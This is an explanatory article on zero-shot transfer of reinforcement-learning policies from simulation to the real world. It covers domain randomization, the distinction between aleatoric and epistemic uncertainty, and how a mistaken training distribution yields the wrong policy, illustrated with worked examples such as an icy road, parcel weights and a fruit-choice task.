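# Zero-shot transfer of robust reinforcement-learning policies when real-world parameters vary at random

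## What does it mean to move a policy from a simulator to the real world without further training?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Trial and error is expensive on a real robot or car, so engineers usually train the agent in a simulation and then install it on the machine. If the agent gets no further training after the move, this is called zero-shot transfer.

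A simulator never matches the world exactly, and much of the research on transfer deals with that mismatch. Even with an excellent simulator, transfer is difficult because some features of the world change from one run to the next. A road is icy on some mornings, and a delivery robot's parcels vary in weight. No single simulator setting is correct in such cases, and the agent often cannot tell which setting it faces until it has acted. Its best policy depends on how often each setting occurs, and training can easily get those frequencies wrong.

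### Policy, return and level

A policy, written π, is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action, or to a probability for each available action. Today it is nearly always a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. After each action, the environment gives a numerical reward. The return of an episode (one run from start to finish) is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ just below one that makes later rewards count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, J(π).

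Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, study a cart on a short track with a pole hinged to the cart. The first task is to keep the pole upright. The policy takes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity as inputs, and sets the motor voltage between −10 and +10 volts. It earns one point for every hundredth of a second in which the cart is within 20 centimetres of the middle of the track and the pole is within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of vertical. An episode lasts at most 20 seconds, so the maximum score is 2,000 points before discounting.

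The simulator for this machine is a pair of equations of motion with thirteen constants, including the mass of the cart, the length of the pole and the resistance of the motor. A setting of this kind that can differ between episodes is called a parameter, and θ stands for all the parameters together. Fixing every parameter gives a level, which is one particular environment. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis et al., 2022) gives the positions of walls in a maze and the friction coefficients of a physics task as typical parameters, so a maze with its walls rearranged is a new level. The expected return of π on level θ is J(π, θ).

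Simulation can produce far more training data than real robots can. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) cites a robot-learning project, RT-1, that needed 17 months and 13 robots to gather roughly 130,000 demonstrations. The developers of GR00T N1, a humanoid-robot model, generated 780,000 simulated trajectories in 11 hours, according to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026). A simulator is also easy to reset, and engineers can use it to stage rare or dangerous situations. This last advantage may be the largest for a car that has to cope with ice, since real weather would give it very little practice. But simulated consequences are only as accurate as the simulator's models of contact, materials and motors.

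### Zero-shot transfer and the sim-to-real gap

He and Xu define zero-shot deployment as allowing no demonstrations, practice runs or computing time for adapting to the target system. *Physical AI* points out that the term usually means only that nobody fine-tuned the policy on the real robot, and that engineers may still have used real measurements to set the simulator's parameters or choose among candidate policies. The policy can also change its behaviour during an episode in response to what it observes, as long as its weights stay fixed.

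Xu and Tran's balancing policy worked on the real cart at once and recovered when someone tapped the pole as far as about 14 degrees from upright. They then trained a second policy to swing the pole up from its hanging position. It succeeded in a noise-free simulation, but on the real cart the motor voltage jumped from −6.5 to +9.1 volts within two hundredths of a second, the cart slipped, and a plastic wheel broke about two seconds into the run. They added a filter that smooths the voltage, varied some of the simulator's constants during training, and eventually obtained a swing-up policy that worked without any training on hardware, although the failed run on the real cart had influenced its design.

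The usual measure of success is the sim-to-real gap, which Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, define as

Gap(π) = V∗(real) − V^π(real).

Here V^π(real) is the expected return of π in the real environment, and V∗(real) is the expected return of the best policy for that environment. A gap of zero means that the policy trained in simulation has the same expected return as the best policy. Engineers also use "gap" for the physical mismatch between simulator and reality, which is a different quantity. A crude simulator can still produce a policy with a small gap in return if the simulator's errors don't affect the decisions the policy must make.

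This formula treats the real world as one level. Chen and colleagues assume that one environment in the simulator's family is the real one and that the agent does not know which, and *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) makes the same assumption. A road with changing weather does not fit this assumption, because the real world then consists of many levels, each occurring with some frequency. These frequencies form the ground-truth distribution P̄(θ), and the goal is to maximise the average return over it, E_{θ∼P̄}[J(π, θ)]. The natural counterpart of the gap is the best average return that any policy could reach from the same observations, minus the average return of π.

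### Domain randomization

The standard way to prepare a policy for a world whose parameters are uncertain is domain randomization. At the start of each training episode the simulator draws a fresh θ from a chosen distribution, the training distribution P(θ), and the agent plays that level. Training therefore solves

max over π of E_{θ∼P}[J(π, θ)],

the highest average return over the levels that P produces. He and Xu trace the method to 2017, when Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector purely on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A year later Peng and colleagues randomized mass, friction, damping and delay, and their policy pushed real objects without fine-tuning. Policies from randomized simulators now routinely control real legged robots with no real-world fine-tuning, *Physical AI*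 reports, while handling objects typically still takes some real data.

The engineer chooses P. In the method's original form, as Fickinger and colleagues describe it, the engineer picks a broad range that looks reasonable for each parameter and samples uniformly within it. But Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns that a policy optimised across widely different dynamics may favour actions that are safe under all of them, and so behave conservatively even on the ordinary robot.

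Xu and Tran's only policy that swung the pole up on the real cart was trained with three motor constants varying by up to 5 percent. Another policy, trained with four constants varying by up to 10 percent, succeeded in every simulated trial under mild disturbance and in 88 of 100 under severe disturbance, but failed on the real cart. They tested few policies, and the two training runs also differed in how quickly the ranges widened, so the comparison is suggestive at most. It does show that a policy can score well in simulation despite a poor choice of P.

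Using a uniform range also implies that every value in it is equally common, even if no one intends this. The objective is an average weighted by P, so a uniform range for road friction gives sheet ice the same weight as dry asphalt.

### Hidden parameters and the need for history

Black ice is thin and clear, so a self-driving car's camera image is the same whether or not a stretch of road has any. Even if the car measures its own position and speed perfectly, its measurements do not determine what will happen when it brakes, because that also depends on friction, which the car does not measure.

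This changes the kind of problem the agent faces. The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything that bears on the future, so that some best policy needs to look at nothing else. A hidden θ destroys that property: two episodes can show the same state and respond differently to the same action. Chen and colleagues accordingly describe domain randomization as a latent Markov decision process, in which chance picks one process from a family at the start of the episode and the agent does not learn which. This is a special case of the partially observable Markov decision process, the model for agents that see only part of the state. The best policy for it generally depends on the history τ, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode. (A shortage of training levels can have a similar effect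 even in fully observed tasks, as Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, showed.)

The history should also include the agent's actions. When an object moves, a robot needs a record of its own push to tell whether it moved the object or something else did.

On the simulated roads of Jiang and colleagues, a car's past observations can help it choose its speed. Each tile of road is icy with probability q, which varies from road to road. It follows a Beta(1, 15) distribution, which is concentrated near zero and has a mean of 1/16, about 6 percent. Suppose the car can tell whether a tile was icy after crossing it. After n tiles, k of them icy, the expected ice rate is (1 + k)/(16 + n) by Bayes' rule. Ten clear tiles lower it to 1/26, about 4 percent, while three icy tiles among the ten raise it to 4/26, about 15 percent. The sensible speed for the next bend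 differs between these cases, even if the car's position, speed and camera image are the same.

An agent cannot learn from any history, however long, whether the next tile is icy. This remaining randomness is a different kind of uncertainty from not knowing q.

In practice, engineers give the policy a recurrent network, which has an internal memory, or feed it a short stack of recent observations and actions. Lee adds that the history must contain informative measurements. For example, a car that coasts without braking or steering provides little evidence about the ice beneath it.

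### Regret and adaptive curricula

Random sampling can waste a great deal of training on levels that are far too easy or far too hard for the agent as it stands. Regret is one way to find the useful ones. It is the return of the best policy for a level minus the return of the agent's policy on that level, or in symbols, following *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025),

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of J(π′, θ) − J(π, θ).

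An impossible level has zero regret because the best policy does no better on it than any other, so high regret marks levels where the policy still has something to learn. Computing regret exactly requires the optimal policy for every level, which nobody has for complex tasks. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) lists the approximations that designers use instead.

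The gap that Chen and colleagues define is the regret on the one real level. Regret is a severe standard when parameters are hidden, because the best policy for an icy road is fitted to exactly that ice, and a policy that cannot observe the ice cannot match the best policy on every road.

An adaptive curriculum changes the training distribution as the agent learns, using signals such as estimated regret or success rate. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) contrast this with domain randomization, which keeps the distribution of levels fixed. In 2019, OpenAI used an adaptive curriculum to train a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube, widening the range of each parameter whenever the policy performed well enough on the current range.

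### The icy road

Jiang and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a self-driving car trained by an adaptive curriculum. Ice is rare where the car will drive, but the curriculum presents icy roads often because the car makes its worst mistakes and has the most to learn on them. The car becomes good at driving on ice, but it also learns to expect ice. Since it can't tell icy stretches from dry ones in its camera images, it treats every stretch as probably icy and drives very slowly even in fair weather.

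The distortion can also go in the opposite direction. In their driving experiment, the uncorrected curriculum exposed the car to less ice than plain randomization did. When ice occurred at its true rate, the resulting policy had the lowest average return of the four methods they compared.

Making ice exactly as common in training as it is on real roads would correct the policy's estimate of how likely ice is, but the policy would get hardly any practice on ice and might not drive safely when it meets some. Jiang and colleagues designed a training method, SAMPLR, to give the policy enough ice to learn from in simulation while still teaching it the decisions that are best on the roads where it will drive.

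## What is the difference between not knowing a parameter and a parameter that varies?

An engineer setting up domain randomization might give the robot's mass a range of 14 to 16 kilograms because nobody has weighed the robot, and the parcels it will carry a range of 0.4 to 1.2 kilograms because parcels differ. Both ranges work the same way in the simulator. But the robot has one mass, which the engineer could find with a good scale. For the parcels, the engineer needs to know how often each weight turns up.

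In practice, engineers often treat the two cases the same way. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a simulation framework for robot learning, justifies randomizing a parameter on the grounds that it may be hard to estimate or may vary over time, and the remedy in either case is a broad distribution. But the training distribution P(θ) means something different in each case. For the robot's mass, it represents the engineer's uncertainty and should narrow as measurements come in. For the parcels, it represents how often each weight occurs, and narrowing it to the average would train the robot on a weight it will rarely handle.

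### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data would remove it. Aleatoric (or aleatory) uncertainty comes from variation that the agent's observations cannot resolve before it must act. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half, just as for the coin. They could settle the question about the word with a dictionary, but they have no similar way to learn the result of the toss in advance.

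More data reduces uncertainty about a fixed parameter, but it cannot remove the variation in one that changes. Suppose parcel weights are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.2 kilograms, which gives them a standard deviation of about 230 grams. After weighing a thousand parcels, the engineer knows the average weight to within about 7 grams, but the weight of the next parcel is still uncertain by about 230 grams. Suppose the engineer also weighs the robot a thousand times on a poor scale whose independent errors have the same standard deviation. The average of those readings gives the robot's mass to within about 7 grams, and because that mass is fixed, no other uncertainty about it remains.

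Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty usually occur together. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is aleatory, but engineers build their statistical model of it from historical records, so the model also has epistemic uncertainty, which longer records reduce. Similarly, a ground-truth distribution P̄(θ) describes how the parameters vary, but an engineer may not know that distribution.

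"Epistemic" has another sense in reinforcement learning. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) use it for uncertainty due to the limited information an agent has gathered during learning, and they expect an agent to grow more confident the longer it trains in one environment. Simulated practice can reduce that uncertainty but not uncertainty about the real robot's mass, because a billion simulated episodes with masses between 14 and 16 kilograms contain no evidence about which mass is correct.

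### The robot's mass, today's payload and the next icy tile

For a policy that gets no further training, it matters when information about a parameter becomes available. A particular robot's mass is fixed but unknown, and the engineer can measure it before training starts. Lee recommends first reducing such uncertainty by system identification, which means fitting the simulator's constants to measurements of the real machine, and then randomizing over the remaining uncertainty.

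The payload varies, so no factory measurement can determine today's weight. But the robot can infer it within the episode. Once it has lifted the load, its history includes how far the arm sagged and how hard the motors worked, which are evidence of the weight. Before the lift, the policy can rely only on how often each weight occurs.

On a road with icy patches, whether the next tile is icy also varies. The policy can detect the ice only after the car has crossed the tile, when it is too late to change the speed at which it entered. How often tiles are icy therefore matters at every decision, however long the car has been driving.

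Jiang and colleagues first define aleatoric parameters, without reference to time, as those whose uncertainty would remain even with infinite experience. In their formal analysis, a parameter is aleatoric for a history τ if τ leaves its value undetermined, so a payload can be aleatoric at the start of an episode and stop being so a second later. They say such uncertainty arises because the environment may be inherently random or because finding out the value may be impractical. For example, a car could in principle stop and test every tile, but it would make almost no progress.

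A simpler split, common in work on transfer, has no term for a quantity like the payload, which stays constant during an episode but can differ in the next. *Uncertainty Aware System Identification with Universal Policies* (Semage, Karimpanal and colleagues, 2022) writes the real parameters as Θ = θ_r + ε. The term θ_r is fixed but unknown, so its uncertainty is epistemic. The noise ε has aleatoric uncertainty and covers effects such as rolling friction and air resistance, which may change within an episode and which the simulator cannot model accurately. On three of five simulated locomotion tasks, a method that accounts for both did significantly better than a version that accounts only for the noise. The formula suits one robot in an unsteady environment.

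The simulated roads of Jiang and colleagues include all of these situations. Whether the next tile is icy is random, but the car can estimate the road's ice rate q as it drives. Each road's q is drawn from a fixed Beta(1, 15) distribution, and an engineer who did not know that distribution would need records from many roads to estimate it.

### What an ice detector changes

Suppose engineers fit the car with a sensor that reliably detects ice from twenty metres away. The roads are as icy as before, but the car now learns whether each tile is icy before it has to choose a speed. That makes the ice like the payload, a quantity that varies but that the policy can infer in time.

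Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point about classification. If a program measures only one feature of each object, two classes can overlap, which makes some errors unavoidable. Measuring a second feature may separate the classes cleanly. They conclude that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" depend on the setting, and that extra measurements tend to reduce aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data to fit. Similarly, engineers who install an ice detector have to find out how often it misses ice and how often it gives a false alarm.

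A less reliable detector shows why the improvement holds only on average. On the average road, 1 tile in 16 is icy. Suppose the detector beeps for 90 percent of icy tiles and 6 percent of dry ones. If it stays silent, the chance of ice falls from about 6 percent to 0.7 percent. If it beeps, Bayes' rule gives a chance of exactly one half, so the tile's condition is less certain than it was without the detector. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, gives a similar example from house sales, in which a property's predicted chance of selling starts near zero and moves closer to one half once the model is told that it is a Park Avenue penthouse. Averaged over all tiles, the detector still halves the entropy (the usual measure of uncertainty), from 0.34 to 0.17 bits.

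### Is the distinction a fact about the world or about the model?

Structural engineers met this difficulty before machine-learning researchers did. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatory in one model and epistemic in another. They still consider the labels useful because the labels make clear which uncertainties are worth trying to reduce.

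They also give a more technical reason for care, which is that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another. In the icy road example, if every road had an ice rate of exactly 1/16, the chance that three given tiles are all icy would be 1 in 4,096. When q is unknown and follows Beta(1, 15), the chance is 1 in 816, about five times higher, because some roads have a high ice rate and three icy tiles are much more likely on those. A modeller who used the average rate for every road would badly underestimate how often long icy stretches occur. The car can learn about the next tile from the previous ones only because of this dependence.

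The ice detector and an argument about timing both support the view that the labels are relative. The ICLR Blogposts essay *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* recounts Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's reasoning and applies it to chatbots. A chatbot's uncertainty about the right answer is reducible while it can still ask the user another question, but whatever uncertainty remains when it stops asking and has to reply is irreducible. Likewise, the car's remaining uncertainty is irreducible when it commits to a speed.

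But "reducible by more data" is too vague, as Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In Young's construction, every training example comes from one place, where the labels are fair coin flips. At a second place, the label equals a hidden bit that never changes. Examples from the first place give no information about the hidden bit, however many there are, but a single example from the second place reveals it. The usual mathematical measure classes this uncertainty as epistemic, although more data of the same sort will never reduce it. Whether more data reduces an uncertainty therefore depends partly on how the data is collected. Similarly, in robotics, *Physical AI* notes that grasps that never slip reveal little about sliding friction, and that different combinations of motor strength and payload can produce nearly identical motions.

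The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is still disputed. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers use the two words for more distinct quantities than two words can cover. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) reports the opposing position of Sale and colleagues, who defend the distinction and attribute its apparent failures to particular mathematical frameworks. An engineer also cannot rely on a trained network to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. According to the ICLR essay, Mucsányi and colleagues compared estimates of both from twelve methods and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the two estimates carried nearly the same information.

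If the label is partly the modeller's choice, it is fair to ask whether a wrong choice costs anything.

### What the answer is worth

Suppose that in each episode an agent must open one of two boxes, only one of which contains a prize. With probability 0.7 the prize is in box A and is worth 3. With probability 0.3 it is in box B and is worth 10. An agent that doesn't know where the prize is earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average from box A and 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 from box B, so its best policy is to open box B every time. An agent that knows where the prize is earns 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1 on average, which is 2.1 more per episode.

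Bickford Smith and colleagues would also measure the uncertainty this way, by the loss an agent should expect when it takes the best action given its beliefs. Their measure can rank situations differently from entropy. If the two boxes were equally likely, entropy would be at its highest, but the agent would lose only 1.5 per episode through ignorance, because opening box B would so often be right.

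On the first episode, the best choice is the same whether someone placed the prize once or places it again every episode, because the probabilities are the same. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report this as a standard Bayesian argument for ignoring the distinction, and it is correct for a single forced decision.

The two worlds differ from the second episode onward. If the prize never moves, opening either box reveals where it is, and from then on the agent earns an average of 5.1 per episode. Over 100 episodes that comes to about 508, against 300 for an agent that keeps opening box B. If the prize is placed at random again in each episode, knowing where it was last time doesn't help the agent find it, and the best possible average total is 300. The agent can learn only how often the prize is in each box, which is still useful because box A becomes the better choice if the prize is in box B in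 fewer than 3 episodes out of 13.

An agent loses reward by mistaking either world for the other. If it treats a fixed answer as random, it gives up roughly 208 of the 508. If it treats a random answer as fixed, and so opens whichever box had the prize last time, it earns 0.7 × 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.37 per episode, less than if it had learned nothing. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen are right that a modeller's options determine which uncertainties are reducible, but whether the answer persists from one episode to the next is a fact about the world, and the modeller can get it wrong.

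In zero-shot transfer, the policy's weights are fixed after training. If the policy also clears its memory at the end of each episode, it can't carry an answer it discovers after deployment into later episodes, even if that answer never changes. Someone has to find the answer before training ends, or the policy needs a memory that lasts across episodes. Letting the agent look inside a box before choosing would also help, and is worthwhile if looking lowers its reward by no more than 2.1.

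### How often the simulator should redraw a parameter

How often a simulator draws new values for a parameter determines whether the policy trains with a fixed but unknown value or a varying one. *Physical AI* recommends resampling each parameter on the timescale at which it actually varies. An object's mass stays the same throughout an episode, sensor noise changes with every reading, and a motor's response drifts slowly with temperature and wear.

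How often the simulator redraws a parameter affects what a policy can learn. Suppose the simulator draws a friction coefficient uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5, and an episode lasts 100 steps. If it draws a new value at every step, the average friction over an episode has a standard deviation of only 0.03, so every episode is effectively on a floor with friction 1.0 and some jitter. The policy never practises on a floor that is slippery throughout, and it has no reason to remember the previous step. If the simulator draws once per episode, the standard deviation is 0.29. Some episodes are then slippery throughout, and a policy with memory can find out early how slippery the floor is. If the simulator draws once per robot, the friction never changes for that robot, so what the policy learns about it in one episode remains true in the next.

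Drawing a parameter too rarely can be just as misleading. Suppose a simulator chooses once per road whether every tile is icy or every tile is dry, and makes 1 road in 16 icy. The overall share of icy tiles is correct, but one dry tile means the rest of the road is dry. The policy therefore learns to speed up after the first dry tile, and it never encounters ice on a road that started dry.

Published methods differ in how often they redraw parameters during training. Earlier methods from robust control fixed their sample of parameters at the start, according to *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026). *GOTT* (2026), on handling objects with robot hands, resamples all physics parameters at every reset. In *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026), each simulated environment keeps its own friction and object mass throughout training, while random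 pushes occur every 0.75 to 2 seconds. *Ada-BFM* (2026), on humanoid robots, also draws physical parameters once but redraws the depth camera's delay in each episode. In *MorFiC* (2026), four-legged robots train in episodes of about 20 seconds with randomization every 10 seconds, so conditions can change mid-episode, as they would for a robot that walks from carpet onto tiles.

Whether an environment keeps its mass or receives a new one at each reset makes little difference if training runs thousands of environments in parallel (*MorFiC* uses 4,096) and the policy's memory clears at each reset. The policy cannot tell the two cases apart, and the mix of masses it trains on is nearly the same in both. A change within an episode matters more, because the policy can observe it and has to respond.

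Evidence that randomization helps does not establish how often the parameters should change. In *GzDRL* (2026), a quadrotor drone learned to balance an upright pendulum while the simulator changed its mass, inertia and motor constants by up to 10 percent every ten episodes. On 1,000 test episodes with randomized dynamics, this policy scored 643 on average, against 440 for a policy trained with fixed constants. The comparison shows that varying the parameters helps, but not that changing them every ten episodes is better than changing them every episode.

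A parameter that engineers treat as fixed may still change over time. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that many tosses give a good estimate of a coin's bias, but that the estimate is worthless if someone may swap the coin. Tyres wear down, so a measurement of their grip goes out of date within months. A ground-truth distribution can also go out of date. For example, the share of icy roads in January is a poor guide to the share in July.

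## Why does training on the wrong parameter distribution give the wrong policy?

The two boxes in the previous section are a simplified version of a task that Jiang and colleagues built to study this problem. An agent walks through a series of rooms and finds an apple and a banana in the last one. It can eat only one, and it can't tell from its observations which is correct. As with the boxes, with probability q the apple is correct and eating it gives a reward of 3. Otherwise the banana is correct and eating it gives a reward of 10. The wrong fruit gives no reward.

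An agent that always eats the apple earns 3q on average, and one that always eats the banana earns 10(1 − q). These are equal when q = 10/13, about 0.77. For any smaller q, the agent should eat the banana, even if the apple is correct more often than not.

Suppose q is 0.7 where the agent will be deployed, so that, as with the boxes, it would earn 3.0 on average by eating the banana and 2.1 by eating the apple. If the training levels have q = 0.8 instead, the averages in training are 2.0 for the banana and 2.4 for the apple. The agent learns to eat the apple, which is right for its training levels, but after deployment it earns 0.9 less per episode on average than it would by eating the banana. Longer training would not help, because the training levels would still have q = 0.8.

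An error in q does no harm unless the training value and the true value fall on opposite sides of the threshold. An agent trained at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.76 learns to eat the banana, just as it would at 0.7. If the two values do fall on opposite sides, the loss per episode is the difference between the two averages at the true q, which is |10 − 13q|. This is 0.9 at a true q of 0.7, 3.5 at 0.5 and 6.1 at 0.3. The farther the true q is from the threshold, the larger the error needed to change the agent's choice, and the larger the resulting loss.

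### When the frequencies matter

To find out which decisions depend on the training distribution in general, Jiang and colleagues consider an agent partway through an episode, with a history τ behind it. The value of continuing with policy π is an average over all the levels the agent might be in:

V̄(π | τ) = Σ_θ P̄(θ | τ) · V(π | τ, θ).

Here V(π | τ, θ) is the return that π would earn from this point on if the level were θ, and P̄(θ | τ) is the probability of θ given the history. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to P̄(θ) · P(τ | θ), so

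V̄(π | τ) ∝ Σ_θ P̄(θ) · P(τ | θ) · V(π | τ, θ).

P(τ | θ) is the probability that level θ would produce this history. Neither P(τ | θ) nor V(π | τ, θ) depends on how common θ is. The formula omits the overall probability of τ, which doesn't affect which policy is best because it is the same whatever the agent does next.

Training on P instead of P̄ therefore changes only the first factor. In the fruit task, θ has two possible values, and both produce the same history with the same probability because nothing in the rooms depends on which fruit is correct. Only the weights q and 1 − q remain, so the training distribution alone determines the choice.

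If the history has ruled out every level except θ∗, then P(τ | θ) is zero for all the others, and the sum has a single term. Replacing P̄ with P multiplies that term by P(θ∗)/P̄(θ∗), which is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The 2022 paper sets P(τ | θ∗) to exactly 1 at this step, which can't be right when the history includes chance events, such as a locked door that gives way after a random number of kicks. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang's 2023 doctoral thesis, includes the same derivation but corrects this to a probability above zero, which doesn't affect the conclusion.

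The training distribution can therefore change the best decision only when the history doesn't determine θ. Jiang and colleagues point out that this is why a curriculum over goals is safe. If a robot arm is given the target position for a block, it doesn't matter how often each position came up in training, as long as the arm learned to reach all of them.

Training on the wrong distribution can give the wrong policy only if the agent can't determine θ, but even then it doesn't always do so. Suppose a sign in the last room names the correct fruit and is right 90 percent of the time. With a true q of 0.7, the agent should always follow the sign, for an average return of 4.59 per episode. An agent trained at q = 0.8 also learns to follow the sign, so the error that reduced the return by 0.9 without a sign now has no effect. But training at q = 0.2, which was harmless without a sign, now reduces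 the return. Under that distribution, the apple is correct only 69 percent of the time when the sign says "apple". This is below the threshold, so the agent learns to ignore the sign and always eat the banana, which gives an average return of 3.0 per episode at the true q. Whether an error in the training distribution is harmful therefore depends on its size, the payoffs and what the agent can observe.

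### Parameter values that never occur in training

The argument about a fully determined θ also requires P(θ∗) to be above zero. If a parameter value occurs in deployment but never in training, its weight in the sum is zero, and no evidence can raise it.

Suppose the sign in the fruit task is always right, but the banana is correct in every training level, so the agent never sees a sign that says "apple". When it meets one after deployment, its history determines θ, but it may still eat the wrong fruit. It has never received a reward or penalty in that situation, so its behaviour depends on how its network extrapolates. An engineer could give apple levels more weight if they were merely rare in training, but when there are none, the engineer has to add them to the simulator. Jiang and colleagues assume that P and P̄ cover the same values and do not address this failure.

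In practice, a very small probability is much the same as zero. A level with a probability of one in ten million has about a 90 percent chance of never appearing in a million training episodes. *Physical AI* makes the related point that a hand-made range is of little use, even if it contains the true value, when the distribution puts almost no probability near that value.

Simulated tests in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) show how badly a policy can fail outside the values it trained on. The three baseline policies trained with ordinary domain randomization, which varied friction, mass, joint damping and several other parameters but never added springs to the joints. When commanded to move forward at 0.8 metres per second, the policies averaged 0.42 under ordinary conditions and 0.17 with joint damping and friction at the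 top of their training ranges. With springs added to the joints, two of the policies collapsed and the third averaged 0.00.

### Ranges that engineers set by hand

He and Xu conclude from their survey of research up to November 2026 that engineers still choose randomization ranges largely empirically. Published descriptions show that engineers seldom aim to match how often parameter values occur in the real world.

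*Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained an agent in an ideal simulation, then widened each parameter's randomization range until the agent's performance fell by more than 10 percent. These ranges were deliberately unrealistic and were expected to include the true values. Their width reflects how much variation that agent could tolerate, which has no particular connection to how much the parameters vary in the world. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) randomized fewer parameters than an earlier project but over wider ranges, because this made tuning easier.

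The procedure in *Crossing The Gap* (2020) relies more on measurement. The researchers ran a hard-coded controller several times on the real robot, then adjusted the simulator's ranges by trial and error until the simulated trajectories varied about as much as the real ones. Even so, repeated runs on one robot show only how much conditions vary in that laboratory and give no information about parcels or road surfaces the robot did not encounter.

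Parameter ranges that are too wide or too narrow can both reduce performance. In the humanoid study, the researchers compared three sets of ranges, which varied the masses of the robot's parts by up to 20, 40 or 60 percent and most other parameters similarly. They tested the policies in a second simulator set to the robot's nominal values. The error in forward speed was 0.345 metres per second for the narrow ranges, 0.201 for the middle ones and 0.265 for the wide ones. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* attributes losses from excessive width to conservative behaviour. The narrow ranges may have done poorly because of differences between the two simulators, which affect even a nominal robot. Since the test involved only one nominal robot, it can't show which width is best for robots or loads that vary.

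Choosing a range for each parameter separately also fixes how often each combination occurs. Peng and colleagues randomized 95 parameters in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017). If an engineer draws 95 parameters independently and uniformly, the chance that all of them fall in the middle 90 percent of their ranges is about 1 in 22,000. Almost every simulated robot then has at least one extreme parameter, although each range looks reasonable by itself. Real parameters are also often linked. For example, a bigger parcel is usually heavier. Lee warns that implausible combinations can teach the policy to ignore differences that matter.

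### Ranges that widen as the policy improves

Automatic domain randomization, the method OpenAI used for its cube-solving hand, removes the need to choose parameter ranges by hand. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), training starts with a single environment based on measurements of the real robot. The algorithm repeatedly picks one parameter, sets it to the lower or upper end of its current range, draws the others at random and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves that end outwards by a fixed step, and if the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the end back in.

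The final width of each range depends on the policy's skill and on the thresholds. A parameter that makes the task only slightly harder gets a very wide range, even if it hardly varies in the world. Sampling at the ends of the ranges adds further bias. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) report in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* that this sampling took up half the training time in the original implementation. With ten parameters, 2.5 percent of episodes would use exactly the highest value of any given parameter, and another 2.5 percent would use exactly the lowest.

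Tiboni and colleagues avoid that bias with DORAEMON, a method that maximizes the entropy, or spread, of the training distribution while keeping the policy's estimated success rate above a chosen level. It also limits how far the distribution can move at each update. They designed it for a single real system with unknown parameters, where spreading the probability widely is reasonable.

Widening the training distribution is the wrong response when the parameter varies and its frequencies are known. On the simulated icy roads, the true ice rate averages about 6 percent, but the distribution with the highest entropy is uniform between 0 and 1. If DORAEMON reached it, the policy would start every road acting as if half the tiles were icy. After ten clear tiles, it would still act as if the chance of ice on the next one were 1/12, about 8 percent, when the correct figure is about 4 percent. The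 constraint on success would probably stop the widening earlier, but only because the driving had become too difficult.

### How Robust Prioritized Level Replay chooses levels

An adaptive curriculum shifts the distribution deliberately, because some levels teach the agent more than others. In maze experiments that Jiang reports, agents trained with a curriculum solved about 60 percent of attempts on eight unfamiliar mazes, compared with 40 percent for agents trained on random mazes. But the curriculum also causes what Jiang and colleagues call curriculum-induced covariate shift. In supervised learning, covariate shift means that the inputs at test time follow a different distribution from those in training. Here the curriculum causes the difference by moving the training distribution away from the ground truth. They call the shift problematic if, for some history, the policy with the highest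 value under P differs from the one with the highest value under P̄.

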